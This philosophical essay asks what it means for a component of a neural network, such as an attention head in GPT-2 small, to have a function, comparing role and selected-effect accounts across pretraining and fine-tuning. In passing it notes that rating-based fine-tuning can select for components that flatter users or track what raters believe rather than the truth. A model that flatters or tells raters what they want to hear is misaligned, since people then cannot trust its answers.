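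Finding out which of the head's effects caused training to change its weights takes more work, because each derivative combines many texts. Suppose that for one weight in head 9.9, sentences with names contribute −0.4 to the derivative, sentences with dates contribute −0.1, and everything else contributes +0.2. The total is −0.3, so training raises the weight, mostly because of the names. With records of these contributions, researchers could find out how far the head is there because it copies names, instead of having to guess from what the trained head does.

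That guess is risky, because roles can move between components during training. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers disabled four components of a system, one at a time and in pairs, at different stages of its training. They recorded 228 cases in which an update changed which component contributed most to a capability.

Gradient descent is therefore a borderline case on Garson's definition. It fits better with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view, which Butlin builds on. Shea holds that natural selection and learning from feedback can each *stabilise* a feature because of its effects, giving it the function of producing those effects. He names these processes instead of counting everything that persists because of its effects, so the leaking hose doesn't qualify. He justifies the list by pointing out that both processes produce complex systems that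 can reliably bring about particular outcomes.

Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Pictures of pandas produce a pattern of activation that leads to the label "panda". Training preserves that connection because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. Shea's approach seems more sensible for networks. If head 9.9 copies names because doing so lowered the loss, it is hard to see why its function should also depend on its having been selected over an alternative.

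Millikan has another way to assign functions to new structures, which for a neural network depends on what its designers intended. Suppose a chameleon produces a colour pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern has a *derived* function of camouflage, because the skin mechanism that produced it has the function of camouflaging the animal by making such patterns. Engineers use gradient descent to lower the loss by adjusting weights, so we could say that every weight has the derived function of lowering the loss. But this is equally true of head 9.9, which copies names, and head 10.7, which suppresses copies, so we can't learn from it what either head is for.

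### When the training objective changes

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, rewards the model for predicting text. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), this stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, can penalise an answer *because* it is false or incoherent. If it does, a component's selected-effect function can change after pretraining.

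The lack of a designer matters for whether a component can have a function that concerns the world and not only words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that such a function is hard to find in pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their case for such functions mainly on fine-tuning. When people rate a model's answers for truthfulness, internal states that carry accurate information about the world help produce better-rated answers, so training tends to preserve those states.

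Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. They describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed which moves it predicted. Tracking the board helps to predict the next move, so training could have favoured states that do this.

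The argument about fine-tuning has a weakness, because raters can only reward what *looks* true to them. Biology has a similar problem. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, and the state that triggers the snap could be for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that if the two always coincided, both descriptions would seem to fit the history equally well. But what is true sometimes differs from what raters believe, and in those cases fine-tuning favours states that track what raters believe. We should therefore be slow to say that a fine-tuned component is for tracking the truth.

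The right description may be unfamiliar. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to any human concept.

A part can have a function even if the whole system has no goals. According to Butlin, a system has goals only if it learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they would make possible later. A model can't learn to do this during pretraining, because the word it predicts doesn't affect which text it sees next. A head can therefore have the function of copying names in a model that has only been pretrained and has no goals of its own. Reinforcement learning that scores whole responses seems closer to what Butlin requires, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input.

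### A side effect, a new use and a lucky accident

The two notions of function come apart in the following cases.

| Case | Role function | Selected-effect function |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect that never lowered the loss | yes, if it helps explain some capacity | no |
| A component that fine-tuning puts to a new use | gains a new one once the new connection works | gains a new one only if the new use helped to shape or keep the component |
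| A network with the same weights by chance | the same as in the trained network | none |

As an example of a side effect, suppose the weights that make head 9.9 copy names also slightly raise the logit of an odd token that never appears in the training text. This could never have lowered the loss, because any probability the odd token gains comes at the expense of tokens that do appear. The effect survived only because it accompanied something useful, so it is an accident, like the nose's ability to hold up glasses. But if somebody finds a prompt that makes the model print the odd token, head 9.9 may be part of the explanation. The head would then have a role function relative to the model's capacity to print that token, which could matter a great deal to whoever has to fix the problem.

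Suppose that pretraining produced a component that detects instructions for making weapons, because detecting them helped to predict the rest of the text. Fine-tuning then connects it to later components that make the model refuse. McClamrock thinks wings had a similar history. They probably first spread because they regulated temperature, and selection later favoured them for movement. If fine-tuning also adjusts the detector, its effect on refusals may become part of why it has its weights. But engineers sometimes freeze a model's early layers and train only the later ones. In that case, the need for refusals never influenced a detector in the frozen layers. The new connection is there to produce refusals, but the detector still has only its old selected-effect function. The finished weights might be identical in both cases, and then no experiment on the finished model could tell the two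 histories apart.

The old and new functions can also conflict. Garson suggests that in drug addiction, a brain structure might be dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection but functional by the standard of selection among synapses. Similarly, a component that helps a model continue a set of instructions for making a weapon may be doing what pretraining favoured and fine-tuning penalised. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on which stage of training sets the standard.

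The third case adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined a molecule-for-molecule replica of a person produced by chance. In this version, a random number generator happens to output exactly the weights of GPT-2 small. Ablating or patching any component would have the same effect as in the original, so the components would have the same role functions. But they would have no selected-effect functions, because no process selected them for what they do. Butlin similarly accepts that Davidson's replica would not be an agent at first.

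An ordinary download of GPT-2 small differs from the lucky network because its weights are a copy of the trained ones and share their history. But the lucky network does resemble a real case, since every component of every network also has no training history before the first step of training. In the example of the two rivals, head A began with a slight tendency to copy names. That tendency was luck, and copying was not yet the head's function.

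### Malfunction and misrepresentation

Most claims about components don't depend on this history. Role functions are enough to say what a head does, which capacity this helps to explain, and what will happen if a researcher ablates the head. We seem to need the stronger notion only when we say that a component has gone wrong.

Calling a component broken may not always require an appeal to training. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that functional analysis can make sense of dysfunction. One way is to compare a damaged system with undamaged ones. In undamaged copies of GPT-2 small, the analysis of how the model prefers "Mary" relies on head 9.9's copying. A version of the model with zeros in that head does worse because it lacks that contribution. We can therefore call the head broken relative to the analysis of the undamaged model. In this sense, even a component of the lucky network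 could break.

Comparing two models shows that they differ, but not which one is working as it should. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to stop it repeating names from private documents, and one of its attention heads no longer copies them. The head now differs from the original much as a damaged head would, but its history shows that it isn't broken, since fine-tuning favoured the change.

The standard set by a component's training history isn't always the one we care about. If raters reward flattery, training may produce a component whose function is to flatter users. By that historical standard, the component is working correctly when the model flatters someone. People who call the model faulty mean that it doesn't do what its makers want. So the makers' intentions matter for judging the whole model, even though nobody had intentions about the component.

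A model can make an ordinary mistake without any part malfunctioning. When a prompt contains "Mary" several times and GPT-2 small gives "John" a higher probability, its heads may be marking repeated words just as they always do. The model gives the wrong answer because that method doesn't suit the sentence.

Misrepresentation is harder to explain without selected effects. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, neurons that normally detect edges respond where there is no edge. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as an error because the neurons have the function of detecting edges. Suppose Othello-GPT is in the state that normally goes with a black disc on a certain square, but the disc is white. The state's role function helps explain which moves the model predicts, but we can call the state wrong about the board only if it is also supposed to track the board.

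A state does not always represent what it usually accompanies. An animal that hides from predators, for example, may raise many more false alarms than true ones, because missing a predator is far worse than hiding for no reason. Its alarm state then usually occurs when there is no predator, but it still represents predators. Similarly, a component that flags dangerous requests to a chatbot may mostly flag harmless ones. Judged only by what it usually accompanies, it would be a detector of certain harmless requests. But if training kept it because it caught the dangerous ones, most of its activations are errors.

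A claim about what a part is there for therefore needs evidence about training as well as about the finished network. For head 9.9, a researcher could remove all sentences with repeated names from the training text and retrain the model. If no head that copies names developed, head 9.9 is probably there to copy names. If one developed anyway, head 9.9 is more likely to be there to copy words in general, and researchers just first noticed it copying names.
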